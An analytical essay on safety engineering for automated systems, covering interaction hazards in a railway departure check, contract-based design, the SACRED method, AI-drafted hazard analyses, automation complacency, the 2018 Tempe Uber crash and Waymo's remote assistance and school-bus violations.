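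### Interaction hazards as missing requirements

Critics could accept all of this and still deny that interaction hazards need their own method. After any accident in which every part worked as specified, someone can write a requirement for one part that would have prevented it. Harel describes a friendly-fire accident near Kandahar in 2001. A GPS unit held the coordinates of a Taliban target until someone replaced its battery. The unit then restarted in navigation mode and gave its own position instead. It seems obvious that the specification should have required the unit not to present its own position as a target after a restart. On this view, engineers should write better component specifications and test against them.

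STPA's results partly support the critics. The analysis of the departure check produced nine requirements, each for a particular part or group of staff. For equipment, a complete and correct set of component requirements would be enough.

The hard part is getting that set. An engineer who studied the GPS unit alone would probably think it sensible for the unit to show its own position after a restart. Only someone who knows that a soldier may use the displayed coordinates to direct an air strike would see the danger. Finding the requirement therefore means studying the operation, whatever the method is called.

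Someone must also decide which part of the system must meet the requirement. When the driver starts the train 16 seconds after the last image, the railway could give the attendant or the driver less time, or make the permission expire. Each choice has different disadvantages for staff and punctuality.

The objection is weakest when the component is a person. "The attendant must act on every alert" is a clear requirement, but an attendant on a crowded platform at midnight may not meet it.

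### Contracts between parts

Contract-based design is a rigorous way to do what the critics recommend. Engineers write a contract for each part, consisting of an assumption and a guarantee. The part must deliver the guarantee only when the assumption holds. Engineers then check that other parts or the surroundings satisfy every assumption, and that the guarantees together meet the requirements for the whole system.

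| Part | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Interlock | Door sensors work and each permission carries the correct time | No traction power unless the doors are closed and the permission is less than five seconds old |
| Alert screen | Each result from the model carries the correct time | Removes "clear" after one second without a new result |
| AI model | Light, crowding and camera position are within the tested limits | Misses at most one person in 100 |
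| Attendant | False alarms are rare and there is time to look | Withholds permission after every alert until the gap has been checked |

Contracts work well for conventional equipment. Suppose the railway requires that the driver's information is never more than three seconds old. An engineer can add up the time limits in the original specification, which come to 16 seconds, and see before anyone builds the design that it fails. Contracts also simplify replacement. A new interlock can replace the old one without a fresh analysis of the other parts if it needs no extra assumptions and guarantees at least as much. But the three-second limit itself has to come from studying how quickly passengers can reach into the gap, because contracts don't show whether a limit is the right one.

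The AI model's contract is harder to use. Its guarantee is a probability, so engineers can combine it with another part's guarantee only if the two parts fail independently. There may also be no reliable way to check, while the railway is running, whether the assumption holds.

An attendant can agree to follow a rule but cannot guarantee an error rate, because that rate depends on fatigue, crowds and the behaviour of the other parts. For example, if the supplier lowers the model's alert threshold, false alarms will increase. The model still meets its contract, but the attendant's assumption no longer holds. The contract at least shows this dependence, so the supplier knows to consult the railway before changing the threshold.

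A sensible compromise is to use strict contracts for the interlock and the screen, and to treat the figures for the model and the attendant as estimates that the railway keeps measuring. Someone still has to judge whether suppliers have divided the requirements properly. In 2021 the US nuclear regulator's staff said they lacked specific enough criteria for this.

### SACRED and the first sketch of a driverless railway

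Hunter, McDermid and Burton (2024), in *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Railway Systems*, introduce SACRED (Safe Autonomy of Complex Railway Environments within a Digital Space), a method for use before a train is built, when assumptions are easiest to change. They developed it with support from the train manufacturer Siemens Mobility, with a proposed unattended light railway in Berlin in mind. Its trains would use front-mounted cameras to detect obstacles.

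SACRED has seven steps:

1. Turn the idea into a description of where and how the train will operate.
2. Identify hazards from that description and from earlier systems.
3. Check the hazards and possible responses with current operators, for example by interviewing drivers or reading incident reports.
4. Rank the hazards, returning to the second step if the interviews revealed new ones.
5. Plan how to handle failures, including hazards that the system does not detect.
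6. Compare the proposed design with available technology.
7. Set out the conditions under which the train can operate safely.

The second step divides hazards into physical ones, which concern effects in the real world, and digital ones, which concern how a computer represents those effects. In the departure check, the physical hazard might be a child in the gap, and the digital hazard might be that the model's output doesn't include the child. Hunter and colleagues leave the details of this division to later work, so it isn't clear how analysts should treat a hazard that has both physical and digital parts.

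The third step is especially useful for a railway that plans to remove its drivers. Drivers may deal with dangers that no rule book mentions, and the railway needs to learn about these dangers while it still employs the drivers. Hunter and colleagues do not report results from a completed analysis or compare SACRED with STPA, so there is no evidence yet that SACRED finds more hazards than STPA.

### AI assistants in hazard analysis

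Safety engineers increasingly use AI assistants to draft fault trees and FMEA tables. In early tests cited in *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026), experts had to correct about half of the unsafe control actions that ChatGPT-4 wrote for an STPA. In a HAZOP test of four leading models, only 19–37% of the scenarios were valid. Newer models probably do better, but Siddique worries most about the hazards that a plausible draft leaves out.

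Siddique suggests four ways an AI draft could narrow an engineer's thinking. It influences what the engineer regards as a relevant hazard. Checking its entries takes time the engineer could spend looking for other hazards. The engineer may doubt a hazard the AI did not mention. Managers may shorten the schedule because the draft took only minutes.

A mathematical model compares several ways of organising the work. It assumes that an engineer working alone finds 85% of hazards and an AI finds 65%.

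| Arrangement | Hazards found |
|---|---|
| The AI writes a draft and one engineer reviews it | 68% |
| The AI only helps with formatting and paperwork | 84% |
| Three engineers and the AI work separately, then combine their results | 88% |
| One engineer works first, then asks the AI for gaps | 90% |

Siddique chose the inputs for illustration, so these percentages are not measurements. The AI contributes almost nothing to the 88%, since the same formula gives 87.8% for three engineers working without it. The order of work matters less as the AI improves. If the AI alone found 90% of hazards, the formulas would give 91% when the AI writes the first draft and 92% when the engineer works first.

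The advice to let people work before consulting the AI still seems sound, because it takes little effort and nobody knows what share of hazards an AI finds. For the departure check, attendants and engineers could write down their own scenarios, then give the AI the control structure and ask it what they missed.

A railway could compare the two orders with a blind test like the one at the nuclear plant. It would give separate teams the documents from before an accident and see which teams identified the danger. The accident would need to have no published investigation report, since the AI might have read it during training.

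## Drivers and attendants as part of the safety function

Most of the calculations so far used a fixed error rate for staff, such as one oversight in ten. Real error rates depend on the person's job, and installing an AI model usually changes that job.

### Five jobs

A person in an automated operation may act, monitor, confirm, take over or handle unforeseen events. Each of these tasks requires different information, time and practice.

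| Job | Example | Information needed | Time available | Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acting | The driver starts the train | A view of the platform and feedback from the controls | The driver largely sets the pace | Comes with the work |
| Monitoring | The attendant watches for signs that the camera is failing | What correct results look like, and another view of the gap | Hours in which little happens | Needs examples of failure, which are rare in service |
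| Confirming | The attendant checks the camera's result before giving permission | A view of the gap that does not depend on the camera | A few seconds per train | Frequent, but the answer is almost always "clear" |
| Taking over | The attendant checks every door by eye when the camera breaks | When the camera stopped working and what it had last checked | Seconds in a moving car, longer at a platform | Regular sessions without the camera |
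| Handling the unforeseen | Smoke fills the stairs while the doors are closing | Broad knowledge of the train, the station and the other staff | Varies | General problem-solving, since nobody can rehearse an unknown event |

Before the railway installs the camera, the attendant looks along the train and decides whether it may leave. Afterwards, the attendant confirms an on-screen result that is nearly always right. The rule book may describe both duties as "check that the gap is clear", even though they are different tasks. The attendant must also notice if the camera freezes, take over the check if it does, and deal with the smoke.

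### What train drivers infer

Projects to automate trains often concentrate on detecting obstacles, but drivers do more than see them. *Beyond object identification* (Müller and Schmidt, 2024) examined how drivers judge the danger in what they see. The researchers showed 33 train drivers 15 still images from a train's viewpoint, including a busy platform, a track worker and a pram on the rails. The drivers rated the danger in each image, gave reasons, and described what would make the situation safer or more dangerous. The researchers sorted the resulting 11,741 statements by topic.

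About 40% of the statements concerned people, 18.5% concerned objects and animals, and most of the rest concerned the surroundings and the running of the train. Only about a quarter of the statements about people dealt with who they were or how many there were. Drivers mentioned what people could perceive, what they knew or what they intended (7.1% of all statements) slightly more often than where those people were (6.9%).

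The abandoned pram received one of the highest danger ratings, 8.0 out of 10, although no person was visible. "Where there's a pram, there's a mother", one driver said, and expected her to run onto the track to save it. The platform with the most people received the lowest rating, 1.9, because people belong on platforms. Several drivers worried less about a car already on a level crossing than about one still approaching it, since the car on the crossing would be gone by the time the train arrived. A small yellow object on a rail worried some of them because it might be a brake shoe that could derail the train.

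Müller and Schmidt conclude that no simple rule about objects and positions captures these judgments. Some of the judgments also rely on knowledge that no camera image contains. A driver familiar with the route may know that a tree has leaned towards the track for months, or that swimmers cross the line to reach a lake in summer. For *Insights from Railway Professionals*, Hunter, McDermid and Burton (2025) interviewed eight British rail professionals. Two of them said that learning a new route takes several weeks, sometimes months, of riding in the cab, followed by an exam.

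Replacing the driver with an object detector therefore removes a source of predictions. The same loss can occur at the departure check. Suppose a small child has boarded and the parent is still on the platform, folding a pram. The gap is empty, so the camera correctly reports "clear". An attendant watching the platform would expect the parent to reach for the closing doors and would hold the train, but one watching the screen might not.

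The study does not show that drivers' inferences prevent collisions. Its percentages depend on the choice of images, and the questions encouraged drivers to imagine changes. Müller and Schmidt chose still images so that drivers would put into words what they normally grasp at once, but drivers at full speed may not have time to use every clue they mentioned. A detector that picks up the pram in time for the train to stop would be more useful than a driver who correctly predicts the mother's arrival too late to brake.

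### How the human safeguard weakens

Over-reliance, also called automation complacency, means trusting automation more than its performance justifies and therefore checking it too little. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a crash report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), cites research that people are worse at detecting failures when failures are rare. Making an AI model more reliable can therefore cause the person monitoring it to miss a larger share of its failures.

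People may also disregard alerts after too many false alarms, like the Shinkansen attendant in Suzuki's scenario who ignored the gap sensor. They can disregard a genuine alert, too, if it comes too early. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) report in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* that drivers may mistake an early request to take control for a false alarm. Reducing false alarms helps, but it can also make staff more confident that nothing is wrong when no alarm sounds.

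Mode confusion occurs when someone is wrong about what the automation is doing or who is in control. George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, tested a deliberately simple steering system that could easily cause it. A driver who turned the wheel firmly got full control, but once their force had stayed below a threshold for more than a second, the automation gradually took the steering back without a sound. A driver who had relaxed their grip after avoiding one obstacle might think they were still steering.

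Skill loss is the decline of an ability that a person no longer uses. An attendant who has relied on the camera for two years may be slow to check a crowded train by eye when the camera breaks.

All of these problems can occur without a broken part. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, noted that the car industry's main standard on malfunctions did not treat such problems as hazards, because it defined a hazard as a source of harm from malfunctioning behaviour. They recommended widening the definition.

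### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper mainly about industrial plants, Bainbridge (1983) argued that automation can make the operators' work harder. Designers who regard operators as unreliable automate whatever they can. The operators are left with the tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate, and must also watch the machine and take over when it fails.

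Monitoring is hard because little happens. Bainbridge cites vigilance studies showing that even highly motivated people cannot watch effectively under these conditions for more than about half an hour. An alarm can replace this monitoring, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Requiring operators to keep a log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Also, if a company installed a computer because it makes better decisions than people, the person checking those decisions has little basis for overruling them.

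Taking over is hard because the operator is out of practice and lacks an up-to-date picture of the process. Operators who controlled plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing, but someone who must take over suddenly has no time to do this. Something has probably also gone wrong, so the operator needs more skill than usual. Bainbridge feared that early automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would never acquire.

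The paper's remedies include having operators control the process by hand for a short period each shift, or practise on a simulator. Where stopping is simple and cheap, the machine should stop itself. Where a failure develops within seconds, the response must be automatic, and if engineers cannot make it reliable and failure would be unacceptable, nobody should build the process. The departure check is a relatively easy case by this standard, because the train is already standing still and can usually stay there while somebody looks. The driver of a car at full speed has no such pause.

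Automation leaves people the tasks that designers have not worked out how to automate. People do some of these badly, such as watching a screen that almost never changes, but the train drivers reasoned well about the pram. The common summary that automation leaves people the tasks they do worst therefore fits monitoring better than it fits the other remaining tasks.

### Experiments on taking over

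Bainbridge's paper is mostly argument, so later experiments are a useful test of its claims. Liang and colleagues reviewed 100 articles about cars that drive themselves until they reach their limits and then ask the driver to take control. They define takeover time as the interval between the request and the driver's first deliberate input, such as pressing the brake pedal more than 10% of the way down.

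Takeover time averaged 2.72 seconds across 520 cases from the literature, though study means ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Across 1,143 takeovers in real cars from four manufacturers, it averaged 1.14 seconds. The table gives some of the review's comparisons. The effect size is the difference between the two means divided by the typical spread among drivers.

| Comparison | Mean takeover times | Effect size |
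|---|---|---|
| Younger drivers: light or heavy traffic | 2.58 s and 3.52 s | 0.9 |
| Younger drivers in light traffic: no other task or a phone conversation | 2.58 s and 2.76 s | 0.2 |
| Drivers who were reading: younger or older | 3.61 s and 4.33 s | 0.4 |

Traffic had a large effect here, and the phone conversation had a small one. The effect of age is less clear, because the experiment that varied traffic found no significant difference between younger and older drivers.

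These results are somewhat more encouraging than Bainbridge's account, because most drivers respond within a few seconds of a clear request. But their first input may be a bad one. When the car leaves little time, drivers react faster but control the vehicle worse. More time helps up to a point, but beyond that it adds little and the request may seem like a false alarm. A few drivers are also much slower than average, so a time limit based on the mean would be too short for them. Liang and colleagues therefore propose predicting each driver's takeover time and adding a margin, which would require the car to judge correctly how ready the driver is.

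All these times are measured from a request, which the driver does not get when a perception system fails silently. George and colleagues created this situation in a simulator with 24 drivers, each of whom completed eight automated drives of about 100 seconds. In each drive, the automation steered towards a motorcyclist as if it had not detected them, and only the driver could prevent a collision. In half of the drives, the driver and the automation both applied force to the steering wheel throughout. The more their forces conflicted, the less the driver felt that the car understood them. Drivers also disliked it when the wheel resisted their corrections, and such resistance is a serious fault in a design that relies on drivers to correct the automation.

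This experiment provides little evidence about vigilance, however, because the researchers had told the drivers that the system might fail, and it did so on every automated drive. Bainbridge worried about people who monitor a system for weeks without seeing it fail. *When Context Dominates* (2026) cites evidence that long periods of passive monitoring do reduce vigilance, slow takeovers and increase the risk of a crash when the automation fails. The evidence therefore supports Bainbridge more strongly on monitoring than on the first seconds after a warning.

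### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated Uber test car killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road outside a crosswalk in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat to supervise the system, which was driving at about 45 mph (72 km/h). The NTSB reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data and its inward-facing camera.

| Seconds before impact | Automated system | Operator |
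|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not yet detected the pedestrian | Looks down towards a phone |
| 5.6 | Detects her and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other" | Still looking down |
| 2.6 | Reclassifies her as a bicycle, outside the car's path | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Reclassifies her as "other", partly in the car's path, and plans to steer around her | Still looking down |
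| 1.2 | Reclassifies her as a bicycle, predicts a collision and suppresses braking for one second | Looks up at about 1 second |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and begins planning a gradual slowdown | Looking ahead |
| 0.02 | Disengages as the operator steers | Steers left |

The car hit the woman at 39 mph (63 km/h), and the operator braked 0.7 seconds later.

A component test that counted only whether the system found an object would have scored this as a success, because the system detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact. But it failed to predict where she was going. Whenever her classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. It was also not designed to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, although Uber had its operators practise for this with dummies that stepped into the road.

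Uber suppressed the braking deliberately because it was concerned that false alarms would cause violent, unnecessary manoeuvres. If avoiding a collision required very hard braking, the system waited one second while it checked the danger or the operator took over. It did not alert the operator when this second began. After the wait, the system braked if the maximum permitted braking could still prevent the crash. If not, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually, even though braking hard could have made the impact less severe.

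The design thus relied on an attentive operator. Records show that the operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving on public roads, the operator looked down towards the phone 34% of the time, once for 26.5 seconds without a break. The NTSB estimates that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start responding, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

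The same trip shows how much a warning matters. About 19 minutes before the crash, the system announced that it was disengaging, and the operator took control three seconds later. But an alert 1.2 seconds before the impact would still have come too late if the operator had again taken three seconds to respond.

The Volvo's own emergency braking could have acted in time, but Uber had switched it off during automated driving because the two companies' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement, assuming perfect sensors. Its system avoided the collision in 17 without the driver's help and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

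Uber had weakened the human safeguard as well. Until autumn 2017, each car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events on a laptop. Uber then gave both tasks to the driver, who recorded events on a simpler tablet. This change allowed Uber to run more cars. The company had cameras facing the operators but seldom reviewed the video. Even so, it found 18 operators who had broken its phone rules between April 2017 and February 2018, and it retrained nine and dismissed nine. It had no safety division and no manager whose only job was safety.

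The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision and lack of measures against complacency, the impaired pedestrian's decision to cross there, and Arizona's insufficient oversight. Uber resumed testing in December 2018 with two people in each car, an alert when the driver looked away for several seconds, and the Volvo's emergency braking switched on. It also required a break after two hours in the driver's seat, four times the half-hour in Bainbridge's paper, although a city street gives people more to look at than a quiet control panel.

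### A better model and a worse system

The Tempe operator was least attentive during the kind of driving that the automation usually handled well. A simple calculation shows how such dependence could affect the departure check. The figures are illustrative, and the attendant is assumed to act on every alert.

Suppose the AI misses 1% of the people in the gap, and an attendant working without the AI misses 10%. If their misses are independent, together they miss 1% × 10% = 0.1%.

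The calculation should use the share of people missed by the AI whom the attendant also misses. This share may well exceed 10%, since a dark coat can hide a person from both and a screen showing "clear" gives the attendant less reason to look. If the attendant misses 30% of the people the AI missed, the joint miss rate is 0.3%, three times the predicted 0.1%.

The supplier then releases a better model that misses only 0.5% of people. Its alerts are so dependable that attendants stop looking carefully when there is no alert, and they now miss 80% of the people the AI misses. The share of people missed by both the AI and the attendants rises to 0.4%.

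| | AI misses | Attendant misses, out of those | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, if independent | 1% | 10% | 0.1% |
| Original model, with dependence | 1% | 30% | 0.3% |
| Better model, with greater reliance | 0.5% | 80% | 0.4% |

The supplier has halved its model's miss rate, but the railway has become less safe because the attendant relies more on the model. The new model would have improved safety if the attendant's share had stayed below 60%. Consider a station with 400 departures a day, where a person is in the gap at one departure in 1,000. The figure that assumes independent misses implies that the model and the attendant both miss a person about once every seven years. With the better model and the greater reliance, this happens about once every 20 months.

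The same figures affect the earlier SIL calculation, in which a human barrier that stopped nine failures out of ten earned a factor of ten. An attendant who overlooks 30% of the AI's misses lets three in ten through, so the factor is only 1/0.3, or about 3.3:

10⁻⁹ × 100 × 3.3 = 3.3 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour.

The function now needs SIL 2 instead of SIL 1. At 80%, the factor falls to 1.25 and the rate to 1.25 × 10⁻⁷, which is close to the SIL 3 boundary. Engineers set the level before they develop the software, but reliance may take months of service to build up. The human factor should therefore be a cautious estimate that the railway checks later.

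In *The Missing Variable*, Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2025) also argue that standard risk equations leave out such interactions. They propose adding a variable for how well the AI, its operators and the organisation fit together, ranging from just above zero to two, with values above one increasing the risk. They are right about the omission, but the scale looks too narrow. If the variable simply multiplied the risk, it could at most double it, while the true rates in the example are three and eight times those calculated by assuming independence.

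Measuring the attendant's share would be more direct. A railway could place a dummy in the gap of a train that is not going to leave, withhold the alert and record whether the attendant notices. Because the share is large, this takes far fewer trials than measuring the AI's rare misses. If attendants missed 30 dummies out of 100, the 95% range would be roughly 21% to 39%. The best test would use 100 attendants once each, after they have used the camera for several months. But Bainbridge warns that artificial failures can destroy operators' trust in the machine.

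The railway could also try to reduce the dependence by having attendants record their own judgment before the screen shows the AI's result. This would take a few seconds per train and might not work. Bainbridge mentions a study in which computer assistance made performance worse, because operators made the decisions themselves anyway and checking the computer added to their workload. The railway should test the procedure with dummies before adopting it.

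### Rescue and blame

The case against relying on people can be overstated. Accident reports describe the times when a person failed to rescue the automation, but successful rescues often go unreported, so counting accidents alone makes people look less useful than they are. The 1,143 takeovers in real cars show how often people step in, although nobody knows how many of those takeovers prevented a crash.

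Some rescues succeed only in part. In one of Uber's earlier incidents, an oncoming vehicle entered the test car's lane, and the operator took control and steered away but hit a parked car. In a tally of collisions, this would count against the operator, even though a head-on crash might have been much worse. Removing the operator would eliminate both such errors and such rescues, so a railway or car company needs to estimate both before deciding whether to do so.

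The last person who could have acted is easy to blame because that person's mistake is usually visible. Madeleine Clare Elish, a researcher on technology and society, calls this person's position a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, a human operator with limited control absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

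The Tempe operator bore some responsibility for the crash, because Uber banned phones, the operator had completed three weeks of training, and watching the road was the main task. But Uber knew from its few checks that other operators were using their phones, and decades of research had shown that people monitor reliable automation badly, so it could have foreseen that some operator would look away. George and colleagues add that partial automation can reduce drivers' own sense of responsibility, even though the law still holds them responsible.

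British rail investigators avoid this mistake by not assigning blame, and the professionals whom Hunter and colleagues interviewed described the same attitude among railway staff. The NTSB does not assign blame either, but its statement of probable cause begins with the operator, and a reader who stops there would miss the suppressed braking and the absence of a second operator. If a railway dismissed an attendant for overlooking a child whom the camera had also missed, the next attendant would have the same screen and probably come to trust it just as much.

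## Remote assistance and operating procedures

A driverless taxi has nobody on board who can take over. When its software cannot interpret a scene, it may send a question to a remote assistance agent, who sees the street only through the car's cameras. Like the platform attendant, the agent is a human safeguard whose effectiveness depends on the surrounding design, including how engineers word the question, how many other cars are waiting for an answer, and what the company's procedures require when something goes wrong.

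### From question to action

Much of what the public knows about these agents comes from letters that seven companies sent to US Senator Edward Markey in February and March 2026. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, likens the role at Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, to that of a dispatcher who advises human drivers. The fullest account comes from the letter by Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. Its agents do not follow any car continuously. They work through requests in roughly this order:

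1. The car meets something ambiguous, such as an unusual road closure. Waymo's software may send a question even when it could confidently proceed.
2. The system picks a free agent who has passed the test for that type of question. Some questions are as simple as whether the cabin is clean, while others ask for a path around an obstacle.
3. Camera images travel to the agent. Waymo's median one-way delay is about 150 milliseconds to its US centres and 250 to those in the Philippines.
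4. The agent looks and answers, on average within "a matter of seconds" of the request. In the vast majority of cases, the software has settled the question by itself before then.
5. The software compares the answer with what its sensors show at that moment, and uses or rejects it.
6. The car acts, with its own software steering and braking, and the agent moves on to the next request.

Waymo illustrates the fifth step with a car that delayed taking a suggested path because a cyclist was about to cross it.

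Transmission delay matters less in remote assistance than in remote driving, because agents mostly advise cars that are standing still or moving slowly. A car at 35 mph travels about 4 metres in 250 milliseconds, which is a serious handicap for someone trying to brake it from another continent. In remote assistance, most of the danger comes from the agent's thinking time, because the scene keeps changing while the agent decides. A child walking at 1.4 metres per second covers 35 centimetres in 250 milliseconds and 7 metres in five seconds. As in the departure check, the scene has to be reassessed just before the vehicle moves.

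### A wrong answer in Austin

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, describes an incident in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. At about 7:55 a.m., a school bus stopped to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing, and it had extended its two stop arms, the signs that swing out to tell other drivers to stop.

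An empty Waymo car approaching from the opposite direction was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus with its stop arms out. Three human drivers then passed the bus. The car sent a question to a remote agent in Novi, Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth human driver passed the bus. The agent answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. A fifth human driver followed it. There was no crash.

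A component tester would find little wrong with the car's perception. The car stopped before anyone else did and asked about the right fact, and the link carried the question and the answer. The remaining fault is the agent's one mistake, and the obvious remedy is training. According to Waymo's letter, the company withdraws an agent's certification instantly after a mistake and requires retraining before the agent returns to live work. An article in the trade magazine School Bus Fleet, *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026), also attributes the violation to human error in its headline, which goes too far because the NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause.

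A tester could measure how often remote assistance agents make mistakes by using recordings of real events, which Waymo already uses to train them. If agents judged 3,000 recorded bus encounters without a mistake, the 3/n rule would support an error rate of at most one in 1,000, though only for buses and lighting like those in the recordings.

A system analyst would write down the unsafe control action, "the agent answers 'No' while the bus's signals are active", and ask why a competent person might do that. The NTSB has not published what the agent saw, so the following reasons are only possible explanations.

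The question has two parts, so "No" could mean that the vehicle is not a school bus, that its signals are off, or that the agent can't see any signals. Flashing lights are also dark for part of every cycle, so a brief look could miss them. According to School Bus Fleet, Waymo has been working with the school district on tests of stop-arm lighting patterns, which suggests that the company takes this possibility seriously. The agent may also have seen human drivers pass the bus and concluded that it was not loading. Waymo measures its agents on handling time as well as correctness, which gives them a reason to answer quickly.

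A wrong "No" is also much more dangerous than a wrong "Yes", because it sends a car past children who may be crossing instead of making a passenger wait until the bus leaves. Yet one agent's answer was enough for either. Waymo could ask separately whether the lights are flashing and whether a stop arm is out, offer "can't tell" as an answer, and require a second agent to confirm before a car passes a bus. The second agent would add to the workload, and would help less than it seems if both agents see the same poor image. A simpler rule would keep the car still until the bus drives off or the car's own sensors clearly show that the bus's signals are off.

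Retraining one agent does not address any of this. If a fleet sent 1,000 questions about active school buses in a week and agents answered 99.5% of them correctly, five cars would still get permission to pass.

The same reasoning applies to the departure check. If the railway let control-centre staff decide whenever the camera returned "no result", the screen should first display "Can you see the whole gap at door 4?" and only then "Is it empty?" Otherwise, a staff member viewing the image from a dirty lens might truthfully report seeing nobody.

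### A recall that fixed one cause

Waymo had tried to fix the school bus problem two months before the January incident. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the US car safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), attributes the problem to a software release, not to remote agents. The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September 2025 and changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. Waymo's cars have features that keep them from blocking priority vehicles such as buses. After the release, some cars stopped for a school bus, calculated that they might be in its way, and drove on to clear the road.

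The existing features for giving way caused this behaviour only when combined with the new predictions. Engineers who tested the predictions alone might well have measured an improvement. Only a test that followed the car through the whole encounter, until the bus folded its stop arms, would have exposed the danger.

Waymo installed a fix on all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November 2025 and filed the recall in December. It knew of 12 related citations and no collisions, but violations continued. In *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066*, Austin's school district (Austin ISD) complained to Waymo of 19 violations since the start of the school year, five of them after a reassuring letter from Waymo on 5 November. Some of those five may have involved cars still waiting for the fix, but that can't explain the later ones. Education Week (2026) reports that the district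 had counted 23 by January, including some after the recall.

The fix stopped cars from moving out of courtesy to the bus when they should have stayed still. It could not help when a remote agent had just told the car that there was no active school bus. Based on the published facts, the January car ended up in the same hazard through a different cause. Analysts who started from the hazard would have looked for both causes.

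In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether an earlier recall worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that it covers 2,895 cars, and that most of the incidents the regulator identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. The violations therefore continued, but the fix may still have reduced them, since the faulty release had been in wide use for only about two months beforehand. If a fleet had ten violations a month for two months before a fix and three a month afterwards, 21 of its 41 violations would have happened after the fix by the end of the seventh month.

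Waymo says it has received no school bus citations since March 2026 (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). That is encouraging, but schools were closed for part of that time, and a citation requires someone to record the violation. Koopman notes in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that most reports come from Austin because its buses carry enforcement cameras.

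It is also unclear whether Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers around school buses. Waymo's chief safety officer said the company was confident that they are, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026). Human drivers commit the vast majority of Austin's thousands of stop-arm violations, and five of the six vehicles that passed the bus on 12 January had human drivers, but human drivers also far outnumber Waymo cars. Koopman, who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, estimates that Waymo's record is perhaps ten times worse than theirs, but calls this a back-of-the-envelope figure and doesn't give the calculation. A proper comparison would require counting how often each group encounters a stopped school bus.

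Waymo could have reduced the risk before anyone understood the causes by stopping operations during the hours when children use the buses, as the school district asked. Topka, the director of NHTSA's defects office, asked whether it had done so or planned to. Koopman writes that Waymo refused, and that it could also have put safety drivers in the cars or used bus-tracking apps to keep away from stops. A pause carries some risk too, since some passengers would have switched to human drivers, who also pass buses. It still seems the better choice after a fix has failed, because it works whatever the cause is. A company can write a rule in advance, for example that a second violation after a fix suspends service at bus times, so that nobody has to argue for a pause under commercial pressure.

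The NTSB's final report may explain why the agent answered "No". Koopman expected the report 12 to 24 months after the investigation began in January 2026.

### Seven companies answer a senator

Senator Edward J. Markey's letters of 3 February 2026 each contained 14 questions about remote assistance. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by his office, summarises the replies, including some that companies later gave his staff. The table combines that report with the letters.

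| Company | Greatest power of remote staff | Where they work | One-way delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Give advice | Texas, Pennsylvania | Not disclosed |
| May Mobility | Suggest or approve driving choices | Michigan | 100–140 ms, at worst 500 |
| Motional | Approve a plan, suggest a path, direct the car to move or stop | Nevada | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms to it |
| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | United States | 200 ms |
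| Tesla | Drive the car at up to 10 mph | Texas, California | Not disclosed |
| Waymo | Suggest a path; prompt a stopped car to leave a fast lane at 2 mph | Arizona, Michigan, the Philippines | 150 ms in the US, 250 ms abroad |
| Zoox | Suggest a path | United States | At worst 333 ms |

None of the seven companies would disclose how often staff help the cars. Markey's office argues that the public needs this number to judge how autonomous the cars are. Waymo says the raw number of requests is not material because its software resolves most of them before an agent answers. It also says the detailed figures are trade secrets. May Mobility adds that companies count differently, so comparisons could mislead. Motional disclosed no total but said that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6%.

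Waymo has a point about raw counts, since a question about a dirty seat has no bearing on safety. But it could publish the number of answers that changed what a car did, and the share of those that were wrong. Its other figures give only a rough upper limit on how often agents answer. About 70 agents on duty around the clock work about 11,760 hours a week. Spread over the fleet's more than 400,000 weekly paid trips, that is less than two minutes of staff time per trip, including time spent waiting for requests. If each answer took 30 seconds, agents could give at most one for every three miles the fleet drives, though the true number could be far lower.

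Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that nobody has established a limit for remote assistance. Its concern about the extra 100 milliseconds it takes to reach Waymo's assistants in the Philippines seems overstated, since an answer takes seconds. It would be more useful to know how long the slowest 1% of answers take, from the car's request to its next movement, but none of the letters gives that figure.

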